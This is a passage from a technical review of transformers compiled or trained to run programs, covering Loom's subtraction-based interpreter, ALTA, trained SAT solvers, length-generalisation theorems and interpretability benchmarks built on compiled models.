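This is good evidence for the design, but it doesn't show that Percepta's own, much larger interpreter is free of mistakes. The rebuild has since grown to 55 kinds of instruction, most of them modelled on WebAssembly. Its repository, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, lists a run of 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds. A step of 14 nanoseconds hardly leaves time to multiply by full weight matrices, so the fast version probably avoids doing so. Tests of it are therefore only indirect evidence about the network.

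Critics asked why anyone would prefer this to a language model that writes a program and has a normal computer run it. Solving the Sudoku took three minutes at 30,000 tokens per second, or 5.4 million tokens. At five tokens per instruction, that is a little over a million simple instructions, which a laptop could run in a few milliseconds.

Tzamos argues that external tools return only an answer, while the transformer's trace shows every step, but an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps. @austegard.com suggests that the approach is probably useful only if someone needs to train a model through the computation with gradient descent. Hard attention makes such training difficult. A small change to a query usually leaves the same entry with the highest score, so gradient descent gets no signal about which address the model should have looked up. Softmax would provide that signal, but it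 would bring back the leakage and the need to score every entry.

The case is stronger if the same network can also do things that ordinary programs can't. Qwenputer, a compiler that puts a processor into a pretrained language model, is based on this idea. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* builds on Qwenputer.

### Loom: eight layers and a C compiler

In April, Turkcan (2026) returned to the looped design in *Loom* and made it much more practical. Loom has 22 kinds of instruction instead of one and needs eight layers instead of ten. Turkcan published the source code and calculated all the weights. Turkcan notes on the project's website that it is unclear whether the weights of Percepta's model were also all calculated, because Percepta's post describes the interpreter both as something the company implemented and as something the model learned.

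In the standard version, the grid has 155 rows and 1,024 columns:

| Columns | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–31 | Scratchpad |
| 32–95 | Data: 64 slots with one 8-bit number each |
| 96–1,023 | Program: up to 928 instructions |

Each instruction consists of three ten-digit addresses. The smallest values of the first address are codes for the instruction type. The network has about 4.7 million parameters, of which 99.9% are zero.

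Loom doesn't need separate layers for each type of instruction because it turns every instruction into a subtraction. To add two numbers, it reverses the sign of one and subtracts it from the other. To copy a number, it subtracts 0 from it. For a logical operation such as AND, the second layer prepares the result and the fourth subtracts 0 from it.

A single feed-forward layer does the subtraction. For each bit of the result, the layer calculates the difference between the two numbers using only their digits from that bit downwards. If *P* is the bit's place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), the result bit is 1 when the difference lies between −*P* and −1 or between *P* and 2*P* − 1.

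Take 5 − 3, which is 101 − 011 in binary. For the middle bit, *P* is 2 and the difference is 01 − 11, or 1 − 3 = −2. This lies in the first range, so the bit is 1. The differences for the left and right bits are 2 and 0, which lie outside the ranges for those bits, so both bits are 0. The answer is 010, or 2. Six ReLU units per bit are enough to test the ranges, and the layer computes all bits at once. Turkcan proved that the method works for any number of bits and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

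Programs often need to write to an address that they calculate while running, as in the C statement `a[i] = 9`. Loom's STORE instruction handles this by changing the destination halfway through a pass. Suppose the array starts at the first data slot, column 32, and *i* is 5. The second layer fetches the 9 and the 5, and replaces the destination address in the scratchpad with 32 + 5 = 37. The fourth layer subtracts 0 from 9. The fifth layer writes the result to the address in the scratchpad, as it does for any other instruction, so the 9 goes into column 37.

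Without STORE, the compiler has to include a separate branch for every element of the array. For the 81 cells of a Sudoku, that takes about 400 instructions per write, compared with four with STORE. With STORE, the whole solver shrinks from 1,085 instructions to 284 and fits into a smaller grid of 146 rows and 512 columns.

The compiler accepts a subset of C with loops, conditions and fixed-size arrays. Turkcan used it to compile a Snake game, among other programs. Each move takes about 84 passes, or most of a second on a graphics card at around 10 milliseconds per pass.

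Turkcan ran 111 tests: 42 of single instructions, 19 of swaps and other cases where several attention heads might interfere with one another, and 50 of complete C programs. Loom passed all of them, and an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions gave identical results on every tested program.

### Checking the machine once

If a machine carries out every instruction correctly from every valid state, then by induction it carries out any number of instructions correctly. Someone who has checked this doesn't have to test the machine again on each new program. To work out how the network will behave on an untested input, programmers can study the program in that input without looking at the weights.

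Only part of this check has been done for Loom. The subtraction has a proof and a complete test, but fetching, decoding, writing and jumping have been tested only on selected cases. A more thorough test would be feasible. Running all 22 instructions on every pair of 8-bit numbers would take about 1.4 million passes, or four hours on the graphics card, though the test would also have to vary the addresses and the other contents of the memory. A WebAssembly interpreter needs a proof because 32-bit numbers form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and testing a single instruction on all of them would take almost 20 million years even at 30,000 tests per second.

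The check must also cover complete passes, not just the separate parts. Two of Loom's attention heads, which serve the LOAD and FIND instructions, are active in every pass, even if the program uses neither instruction. Turkcan had to give them separate storage so they wouldn't corrupt each other's results.

The machine's limits also apply to every program. In 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 gives −56, which is correct according to Loom's specification but may surprise the programmer. Other cases have no specified result. With 64 data slots, a STORE to slot 70 goes to column 102, which is part of the program area. FIND, which looks up a value's location in memory, works only if the value occurs exactly once. If it occurs in slots 4 and 6, the head averages their addresses, and the digit in which they differ comes out as 0 instead of −1 or 1. The compiler doesn't check that programs avoid this,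 so a program can pass all its tests and then fail when two values are equal.

The length of a run affects the two designs differently. Loom's grid never grows, so with its sharpness of 10 and a gap of 2, at most about two millionths of the attention in an address lookup goes to wrong columns on any pass. The last layer moves every stored digit that is off by no more than 0.1 back to −1 or 1, so small errors can't build up, much as in Omlin and Giles's recurrent networks.

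In a design that writes a trace, longer runs produce more text to search, so the network may have to be larger. By the formula for Brösamle and Eckstein's Turing machine construction, a transformer has 43 layers for runs of up to a thousand steps and 68 for runs of up to a million.

Users can also check individual runs. Loom's ordinary interpreter can rerun a program and compare the results with little computation. AbdelStark's *Transformer VM* describes a system, based on Percepta's idea, that produces a cryptographic proof for each run so that other people can confirm the computation.

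### Programs whose behaviour nobody can foresee

A reliable interpreter can still be unpredictable, because it can run unpredictable programs. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. Predicting whether it ever stops would mean settling the conjecture. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The interpreter's weights don't help predict what a particular program will do, because they are the same for every program.

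Turing's result strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and Loom's memory is finite. A run that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat forever, so in principle someone could detect it by waiting for a repeated state. But 64 slots of 8 bits and 928 possible program positions allow about 10¹⁵⁷ states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

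Many useful programs are much easier to predict. A program that sorts eight numbers can use loops that run a fixed number of times, so it always stops, and a programmer can calculate the maximum number of steps in advance. The Sudoku solver's step count is harder to predict because it depends on how often the solver backtracks. A search of a million steps would take Loom almost three hours. Users can limit the number of passes, but when a run reaches the limit, they can't tell whether the program was about to finish or would have run forever.

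## Does training find the algorithm that could have been written by hand?

The compiled SAT solver shows that a small transformer can carry out DPLL. Pan and colleagues also trained transformers on worked examples of DPLL to test whether gradient descent would arrive at the same procedure.

### Training on a SAT solver's traces

Each training example was a formula followed by a complete trace in the compiled solver's format, generated by a conventional SAT solver. The traces help the model much more than a `SAT` or `UNSAT` label alone would, because they include every step that it will later have to write.

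Pan and colleagues trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, using Meta's Llama language model architecture. They made six training sets of 500,000 formulas each. Each of the three kinds of formula used to test the compiled solver ("marginal" pairs, random formulas, and formulas that favour some literals) had two sets, one with 6 to 10 variables per formula and one with 11 to 15. Memorising formulas would have helped a model little, because more than 10⁵⁶ formulas are possible with just six variables.

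Each model was scored on the share of formulas it answered correctly and the share for which every token in its trace was a legal DPLL step. A formula could have many correct traces because models could make different guesses. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of training and test formulas.

| Variables | Correct answers | Fully correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 99.9–100% | 88.7–99.4% |
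| 11 to 15 | 99.1–99.9% | 86.1–98.7% |

The models did well on unfamiliar kinds of formula when the formulas were within the range of sizes used in training. For example, the model trained on marginal pairs with 11 to 15 variables wrote fully correct traces for 97% of the formulas that favour some literals.

The lowest trace score, 86.1%, came from a model that gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. It therefore reached the right answer despite taking an illegal step on at least 13.7% of the formulas. For instance, it might write a literal as a deduction when no clause forces it, yet still find an assignment that satisfies the formula. Checking only the answers would have made the model seem to follow DPLL much more closely than it did.

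The trained models' accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables than in training. A lack of parameters can hardly be the reason, because the compiled solver handles 20 variables with only 5 million parameters. Unfamiliar tokens aren't the reason either, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable numbers so that even a formula with six variables could contain `20`, and the models saw every token during training. The context window of 850 tokens also had room for the longest formula and any trace the compiled solver wrote in its tests.

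The length of the text is a more likely cause. A formula with 10 variables has at most 176 tokens, while one with 20 has more than 320. A model trained on the smaller formulas never had to find clauses so far back. But the experiment did not vary length and number of variables separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Pan and colleagues plot the compiled solver's perfect scores next to these results, which makes the contrast look bigger than it is. They had compiled the solver for up to 20 variables, the largest size in the test, so the graph compares a model built for all the tested sizes with models trained on some of them. The compiled solver has a size limit too, but they chose that limit in advance.

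### Stopping too early

Trained transformers can fail in the same way on far easier tasks. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy a string of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, or to reverse the string. Tracr can compile a one- or two-layer transformer for each task. The training strings had 21 to 30 letters in some experiments and 31 to 40 in others.

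The error rate rose as soon as the strings were longer than those in training, and it quickly approached 100%. But when copying or swapping, the models mostly got the beginning right and then stopped too soon. To test whether the end-of-text token caused this, Zavoral and colleagues padded every output to 70 tokens with other symbols. The models then switched to the padding too early. They had apparently learned the usual length of an answer as well as how to copy, and they followed the usual length when the two conflicted.

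The models may therefore have been able to copy longer strings if forced to continue, but Zavoral and colleagues did not try this. In the reversal task, even the beginnings of the outputs were wrong. That test is less informative because they used a single layer, and the RASP program needs two.

### ALTA: a program with loops

To study why training settles on procedures with such limits, it helps to have the intended algorithm in a form that can be compared with the trained network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, present a compiler from Google DeepMind for this purpose. (The journal version appeared in 2025.)

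Unlike Tracr, ALTA allows loops. Like the looped transformer of Giannou and colleagues, the compiled network reuses its weights in every pass, and stops when a variable indicates that the computation is finished. It needs no chain of thought. ALTA also saves a lot of space by replacing Tracr's full lookup tables with a list of if-then rules and leaving every variable unchanged if no rule applies. One of its programs translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

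Most of the experiments concern parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One ALTA program solves it by passing a result along the string. Every position starts with its own digit, and only the first is marked as finished. In each pass, an unfinished position looks at its left neighbour. If the neighbour is finished, the position combines the two values with exclusive OR and becomes finished too. For the string 101, this takes two passes:

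| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, finished | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1, finished | 1, finished | 1 |
| After two passes | 1, finished | 1, finished | 0, finished |

The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. A string of *n* digits takes *n* − 1 passes. If each position finds its neighbour by looking one place to the left, the same weights work for every length. Shaw and colleagues also wrote a version that finds the neighbour by its position number, which needs an embedding for every position and so only works on strings up to a maximum length.

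### A shortcut that fits all the training data

A third program needs only one layer. An attention head counts the 1s, and the feed-forward layer looks up whether the count is odd. The lookup needs a separate entry for each possible count.

Suppose the training strings have at most 20 digits. A network with an entry for each count of ones from 0 to 20 gets every training string right, so adding another entry wouldn't reduce its training error. For a string of 21 ones, it has no entry, so its output no longer depends on the count. Its procedure is a *shortcut*, meaning that it agrees with the intended algorithm on all the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

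A test on longer strings could easily miss this. Only about 2% of random 30-digit strings contain more than 20 ones. Even if the network is right only half the time on those, it would score about 99%, and a tester might conclude that it had learned parity. On random 40-digit strings, it would score about 78%.

Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Ordinary training used only the inputs and the correct outputs. *Trace supervision* also used a program's intermediate steps, meaning the value of every variable before and after each layer. For trace supervision, they trained only the feed-forward weights and compiled the rest of the network, including the attention heads.

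| Training | Behaviour on longer strings |
|---|---|
| Steps of the program that looks one place to the left | Correct at all tested lengths |
| Steps of the program that uses position numbers | Failed beyond the training length |
| Steps of the program that counts | Correct only if the string had no more 1s than those in training |
| Ordinary training | Some success, but none with more 1s than in training |

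Trace supervision recovered a general algorithm from only one of the three programs, although all three compiled networks were correct on every test. The result depended on whether short strings use the whole program. No string of up to 20 digits triggers the rule for 21 ones or uses the embedding of position 21, so a network cannot learn either from the training data. The program that looks one place to the left has only seven rules, and strings of up to 20 digits use them all.

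Shaw and colleagues turned this into a method for predicting what training will find. They remove every rule and condition that makes no difference on the training set, then test whether the remaining *minimal* program still works on other inputs. In the parity experiments, the minimal programs failed in the same places as the networks trained on the programs' steps. Shaw and colleagues also proved that if a program has removable rules, the training data doesn't determine all of its compiled weights. If nothing can be removed, the compiled weights are a local optimum in the sense that slightly changing any one of them worsens the training score. Gradient descent still might not find that optimum.

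This analysis is encouraging for addition, because Shaw and colleagues' addition program loops over the digits, and numbers of up to three digits are enough to determine all the rules it needs for numbers of any length.

Ordinary training never found the general parity algorithm, even though a network of the kind being trained can represent it. The trained networks behaved like the minimal counting program, which needs only one layer but has 31 rules, compared with seven for the general algorithm. Results were similar on the task with commands like "jump twice". The compiled program was correct on all examples and needed up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers did poorly on the hardest tests, and adding layers didn't help.

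The SAT experiment falls between the two kinds of training. The traces specified which token to write at every step, but not how to compute it from the formula. A model had to learn how to compare the current assignment with all the clauses in a single pass, and could learn a method that works only for formulas similar in size to those in training.

### A conjecture about short programs

In 2023, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* proposed a way to predict when transformers will cope with longer inputs, an ability known as *length generalisation*. According to its conjecture, a transformer is likely to do so on a task if three conditions hold:

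1. One transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short program in a language called RASP-L can do it.
3. The training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits it but fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that allows only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving a text's length to find its middle. RASP-L excludes such calculations because position embeddings trained on 20-token texts probably won't support them on 50-token texts.

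The experiments agreed with the conjecture on four tasks with short programs and three without:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained on up to 50 numbers, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained on up to 10 symbols, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained on 35 or more, strong at 50 |
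| Copy symbols that are all different | Yes | Trained on up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failed on longer strings |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show that a small difference can matter. If all the symbols are different, the model can look in the original string for the symbol it has just written and copy the next one. If the string is "abaab", there are three a's, and the model has to identify which one it has reached. Zavoral and colleagues also used strings of only two letters, so their models' failure fits the conjecture.

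Better evidence comes from changing a task so that a short program can solve it. For parity, the researchers put a label in front of each digit and had the model write a running result. The input `a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0` produces the output `+ c - d +`, where the sign flips at each 1. The model doesn't have to count, and it can use the labels to find where to look next. All the models trained on strings of up to 40 digits then scored perfectly on strings of 50. Labels and reversed digits made a similar difference for addition. Reversing the digits lets the model start with the ones digit and carry as it goes.

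But writing out steps doesn't always help. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, one set of steps made the models do worse than when they answered directly. Those steps look natural to a person but have no short RASP-L program.

Variety also mattered, as expected from the third condition. Models trained to count on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all. Models began to add longer numbers in the normal digit order when the training data included both the labels and many long chains of carries.

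The paper also describes a counterexample to a rival theory, that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. The task was to check whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five were 1 in every training example. The rival theory predicts that the model will ignore those five, because including them only raises the degree, but the transformer used them and got every test example right. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a 0 takes a single line, and leaving out the last five bits would take extra code.

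Nobody can fully check the conjecture's third condition, because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible. The conjecture also doesn't predict how much longer than the training inputs an input can be before a model fails. And in the parity results with ALTA, ordinary training favored the program with more rules and fewer layers, so a "short" program may not be the one with fewer rules.

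### From conjecture to theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised learner. For each context length *n*, this learner considers all transformers that match the target on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one that is nearly the simplest. Simplicity is measured by a penalty on such things as layers, heads, large weights, numerical precision and attention between distant positions. If the target belongs to a certain class, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to *n* tokens, twice the length it was fitted to.

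Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, another variant of RASP, to show that many tasks belong to this class. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add up such counts, and compare the results. To check whether a text has more a's than b's, it compares two counts. To check brackets nested at most four deep, it verifies that the number of open minus closed brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. But no C-RASP program can compute parity, because none can tell odd counts from even ones at every length.

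C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols. SAT formulas with more variables need more symbols, so this theorem couldn't cover a general SAT solver. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee when the set of symbols grows.

A theorem about an idealised learner doesn't guarantee anything about gradient descent, so its practical value depends on experiments. The biggest test so far is in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026). The test covers regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The paper gives a procedure that decides whether any regular language has a C-RASP program, in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language.

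Two of the example languages look almost the same. In the first, every string is a series of blocks that are either `ab` or `bbaa`. In the second, the blocks are `ab` or `aabb`. The task is to track the automaton's state, which means knowing where in a block each symbol is.

In the first language, a string has one more b than a after both `b` and `bba`. A program can tell the two apart by counting how often a b has raised the surplus of b's to one and how often a b has raised it to two. A complete `bbaa` block adds one to both counts, and an `ab` block adds nothing to either. So when the surplus is one, the string is just after the first b of a `bbaa` block if the first count is ahead, and after `bba` if the counts are equal.

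The same method fails in the second language, where the program has to distinguish `a` from `aab`. Every block brings the surplus of a's to one, but only the long blocks bring it to two. The gap between the counts therefore grows with every short block, so it no longer shows what kind of block the string is in. By Yang, Veseli and colleagues' criterion, no other way of counting would work either. Transformers trained on the two languages performed very differently on longer strings, a difference that earlier theories could not explain.

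The full experiment covered 125 languages. The transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and had to track the state on strings of up to 500. They stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, but their accuracy collapsed soon after that length on the others.

These graphs show the best run for each language. The researchers first searched for a good network size, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping once five runs were perfect on strings of the training lengths. They also removed the position embeddings. The successes therefore show what training can find under favourable conditions, and a typical run may do worse. The failures are stronger evidence because even the best runs failed.

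A C-RASP program can't determine which of two symbols came last when any number of other symbols may have followed. A programmer would find this trivial, and a compiled transformer can do it by attending to the latest matching position. The compiled SAT solver does something similar whenever it locates the most recent separator. C-RASP's limitation may partly explain why the trained SAT models did so poorly on longer formulas, though nobody has tested this.

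### How long do the training examples have to be?

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly studied how much training is enough. Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from some length onwards, but doesn't give that length.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate, in general, how long training strings must be to guarantee generalization to longer ones. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program, then any two programs of that size that accept different sets of strings would have to disagree on some string within that length. One could then find out whether a program accepts any string at all by comparing it with a program that accepts nothing, on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for all C-RASP programs.

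But C-RASP programs can encode equations. For example, a program can check that a string starts with a run of x's and continues with blocks of z's that are each as long as that run. Two x's and three blocks give six z's, which represents 2 × 3 = 6. Similarly, a program can accept a string only if a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for all such equations. The assumed method for computing a sufficient length therefore can't exist, even for programs with only two layers of counting.

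This result concerns all programs of a given size, including very strange ones. Chen, Ma and Li had already found bounds in 2025 for single-layer programs and some two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also found a bound for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. In the worst case, the necessary input length grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a program that accepts strings with at least 2²⁰ a's is short to write down, but on any string of under a million symbols it gives the same answer as a program that rejects every string.

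*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) examines whether it is better to train on more strings or on longer ones. It considers fixed-precision transformers without position embeddings. As such a network reads a string, its internal state can change only a limited number of times, because the network can never return to a state it has left. There is therefore a length *C* such that two such networks that agree on all strings of up to *C* symbols agree on all strings.

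For a learner trained on *N* random strings of up to *K* symbols, they prove that the error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a_C(K)}$$

Here *B* depends mainly on the size of the networks, and ρ is *s*/(*s* − 1) for an alphabet of *s* symbols. The important term is *a*<sub>C</sub>(*K*), the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* random trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. This probability is a lower bound on how often a training string is long enough to take the networks through all their changes of state.

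With two symbols and *C* = 15, a small value chosen for illustration, the probability is 1 in 32,768 for training strings of up to 15 symbols and 57% for strings of up to 30. Doubling the maximum length improves the bound as much as using almost 19,000 times as many strings. Doubling it again, to 60, raises the probability to nearly 100%, but this improves the bound less than doubling the number of strings would. If the maximum length is below 15, the probability is zero and no number of strings gives any guarantee. Henry and colleagues tested trained networks on strings five times as long as those in training, and the results supported the prediction that longer examples can be a better use of a limited number of training tokens.

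As of late 2026, these theories are good at predicting which simple tasks small transformers will learn to do on inputs longer than those they were trained on. None of the theories fully covers ordinary gradient descent, and the experiments use networks trained from scratch on a single task, so they don't measure what today's large language models can do. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also note that in published experiments, transformers trained on inputs of 40 or 50 symbols have kept working at 150 or even 500, but always got worse at some point.

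Henry and colleagues' guarantee also applies only to the error rate on random strings. A network with a very low error rate on those can still be unreliable on an unusual kind of string, as the parity shortcut is on 30-digit strings with more than 20 ones.

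## How do the insides of compiled and trained models differ?

Shaw and colleagues noticed the shortcut in their parity networks because the networks failed on strings with more 1s than any training string. They could have found the shortcut without seeing a failure if they had been able to read the procedure from the weights. Interpretability researchers have built many tools for reading trained networks, but usually nobody knows the correct explanation to compare a tool's explanation with.

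### Marking an explanation against the program

Researchers know what each part of a compiled model does, so they can check an interpretability tool's output against the right answer. For example, one Tracr network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its first feed-forward layer marks the x's, its second attention layer averages the marks, and its other two layers do nothing. Many interpretability tools look for a network's *circuit*, the set of components that produce a particular behaviour. If a tool includes the first attention layer in this network's circuit or leaves out the second, researchers can see that the result is wrong.

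Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests of interpretability tools on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A tool that can't explain a three-line program is unlikely to explain a language model. But a tool may pass only because compiled models are easier to explain, since Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions and sets most weights to exactly zero. A person can often follow the computation just by printing the residual stream. The tests can also be too hard, since some tools might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

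### Features that share dimensions

Trained networks have dense weights, and they often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents.

Two dimensions can store three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read the first feature, a layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with (1, 0). This gives 1 if only the first feature is present. If only the second is present, it gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. Both readings are correct, but if the first two features occur together, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1.

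Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. But it makes a network harder to read, because a value of −0.5 in the first dimension could come from either the second or the third feature. It also makes the network harder to predict, because an input with an unusual combination of features could cause an error that ordinary tests miss.

Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to produce superposition in compiled networks. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses each layer's output into fewer dimensions. The transpose of this matrix expands the values again for the next layer. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original's final output and its output after every layer.

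The network that computes the fraction of x's needed only six of its 14 dimensions to do the task about as well as before. When Lindner and colleagues compressed it to eight dimensions, the learned matrix discarded the dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the task doesn't require, and made the position numbers share dimensions. The dimensions for "this token is x" and for the variable `is_x` partly overlapped, probably because they contain nearly the same information.

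Compression changed the sorting network more. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The difference came from the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. Tracr gives every possible place its own dimension, but the compressed network seems to store the place as a single number. Training changed the encoding even though most of the weights were frozen and the training penalised such changes. Tracr's labels no longer describe the network correctly, so the compressed network can't be used as ground truth.

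### InterpBench: trained networks with a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks with gradient descent, but forced each one to organise its computation like a given program.

The method relies on *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, then repeats the first run with one component's activations copied from the second. For example, if the inputs are x, a, c and a, x, x, the correct fractions of x's at the third token are 1/3 and 2/3. If the copied component is the one that marks the x's, the output for the first input should change from 1/3 to 2/3, and the training penalises any other result.

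An earlier version of this training intervened only on components that had a role in the program. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the other components still influenced the output, so part of the computation happened outside the intended circuit. Their stricter version also copies activations into the components without a role and penalises the network if its output changes.

InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of which have circuits that come from Tracr programs. The last has a circuit for *indirect object identification*, the task of working out that a sentence such as "John and Mary were out shopping, and John handed a drink to" should end with "Mary". The networks look much more like ordinary trained ones. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network.

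Although training enforced the program directly, the program is a reliable description of these networks only on inputs like those in training. On such inputs, the components outside the program's circuit have a constant effect, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this may not hold for other inputs. Setting those components to zero also changed some outputs, which suggests that the networks depend on them in some way.

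Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on the connections between components and discards those with too little effect. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and a second version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and its improved version averages gradients from several points. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it.

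ACDC and the improved version of attribution patching did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on connections was a close third. ACDC was clearly better than the original subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), and a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from that method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found these two methods about equally good.

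The ranking may not carry over to other networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention on the validation data gave the right result. Such small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so the benchmark can't test whether a tool works when superposition is present.

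### Translating weights back into code

Recovering the whole program is a more ambitious goal than finding the circuit. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to turn the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs were equivalent to the original. In one equivalent pair, the original program took the absolute value of a count, while the recovered one replaced negative counts with zero. Counts are never negative, so neither operation changes the result.

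The new programs came from the same random generator as the decompiler's training data. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% behaved like at least one other, so the decompiler had probably seen many of the tested functions before. Thurnherr and Riesen did not test it on trained networks, whose dense weights look completely different from compiled ones. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

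*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids the problem of dense weights by restricting what training can produce. As in Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions. Training selects which variables each attention head compares and which one it copies. Early in training, each selection can be a mixture of several variables, but it gradually narrows to one. A simple procedure then converts the finished network into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

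The code can be quite unlike what a programmer would write. In one program, a head copies the previous token using a separate case for each position: position 2 reads from position 1, position 3 from position 2, and so on. Position 9 reads from position 0 instead of 8, which apparently does no harm in that task. A programmer would write "look one place to the left", which works at any length, whereas the learned list has no case for position 10. Friedman and colleagues also report that training worked less well on longer inputs and failed to find some solutions that people can write by hand.

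### Readable programs that give wrong answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined how often these learned programs are right. Earlier evaluations had counted correct tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted completely correct answers, which makes a big difference on the harder tasks:

| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
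|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These results are for the best networks they found. One difficulty is that the program can be much less accurate than the network it comes from if the network still mixes options instead of choosing one. At one point during training on addition, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

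The counting program had a perfect score, but a formal verifier found an input on which it fails. Given seven 4s, it outputs 6 at every position instead of 7. It counts the 4s correctly, then picks its answer from a list of labels that ends at 6, because no training example required a 7. The readable code helps in this case, since anyone who notices the short list can predict the failure without running the program.

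Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same kind on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. A test on 2,000 random lists from this set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After they added training examples with larger counts, five newly trained networks got every list right. Testing every list is as good as a proof for lists of up to seven values, but it doesn't cover longer ones.

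The program for ranking values by frequency is harder to understand. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returns 4, 4, 1. One line correctly counts four 4s. The last step multiplies this count and many other variables by learned weights and adds up a score for each possible answer. Without the count, 3 would have correctly taken the second position, with 15.89 points to 15.80 for 4. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 points and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program returns 4 instead. Every line is readable Python, but the learned weights in the last step are hard to interpret, and Lee and colleagues could explain only particular answers, not the ranking method as a whole.

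### Recovering formulas

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which produces formulas instead of long lists of cases. Its attention heads mostly fetch single numbers from other positions, and each small feed-forward unit normally combines two numbers. After training, a program searches for a short formula that fits each unit's inputs and outputs, a technique called symbolic regression.

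One task was to compute the exclusive OR of the current bit and the previous one. The extracted code is full of odd constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but after simplification and rounding it becomes

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1}$$

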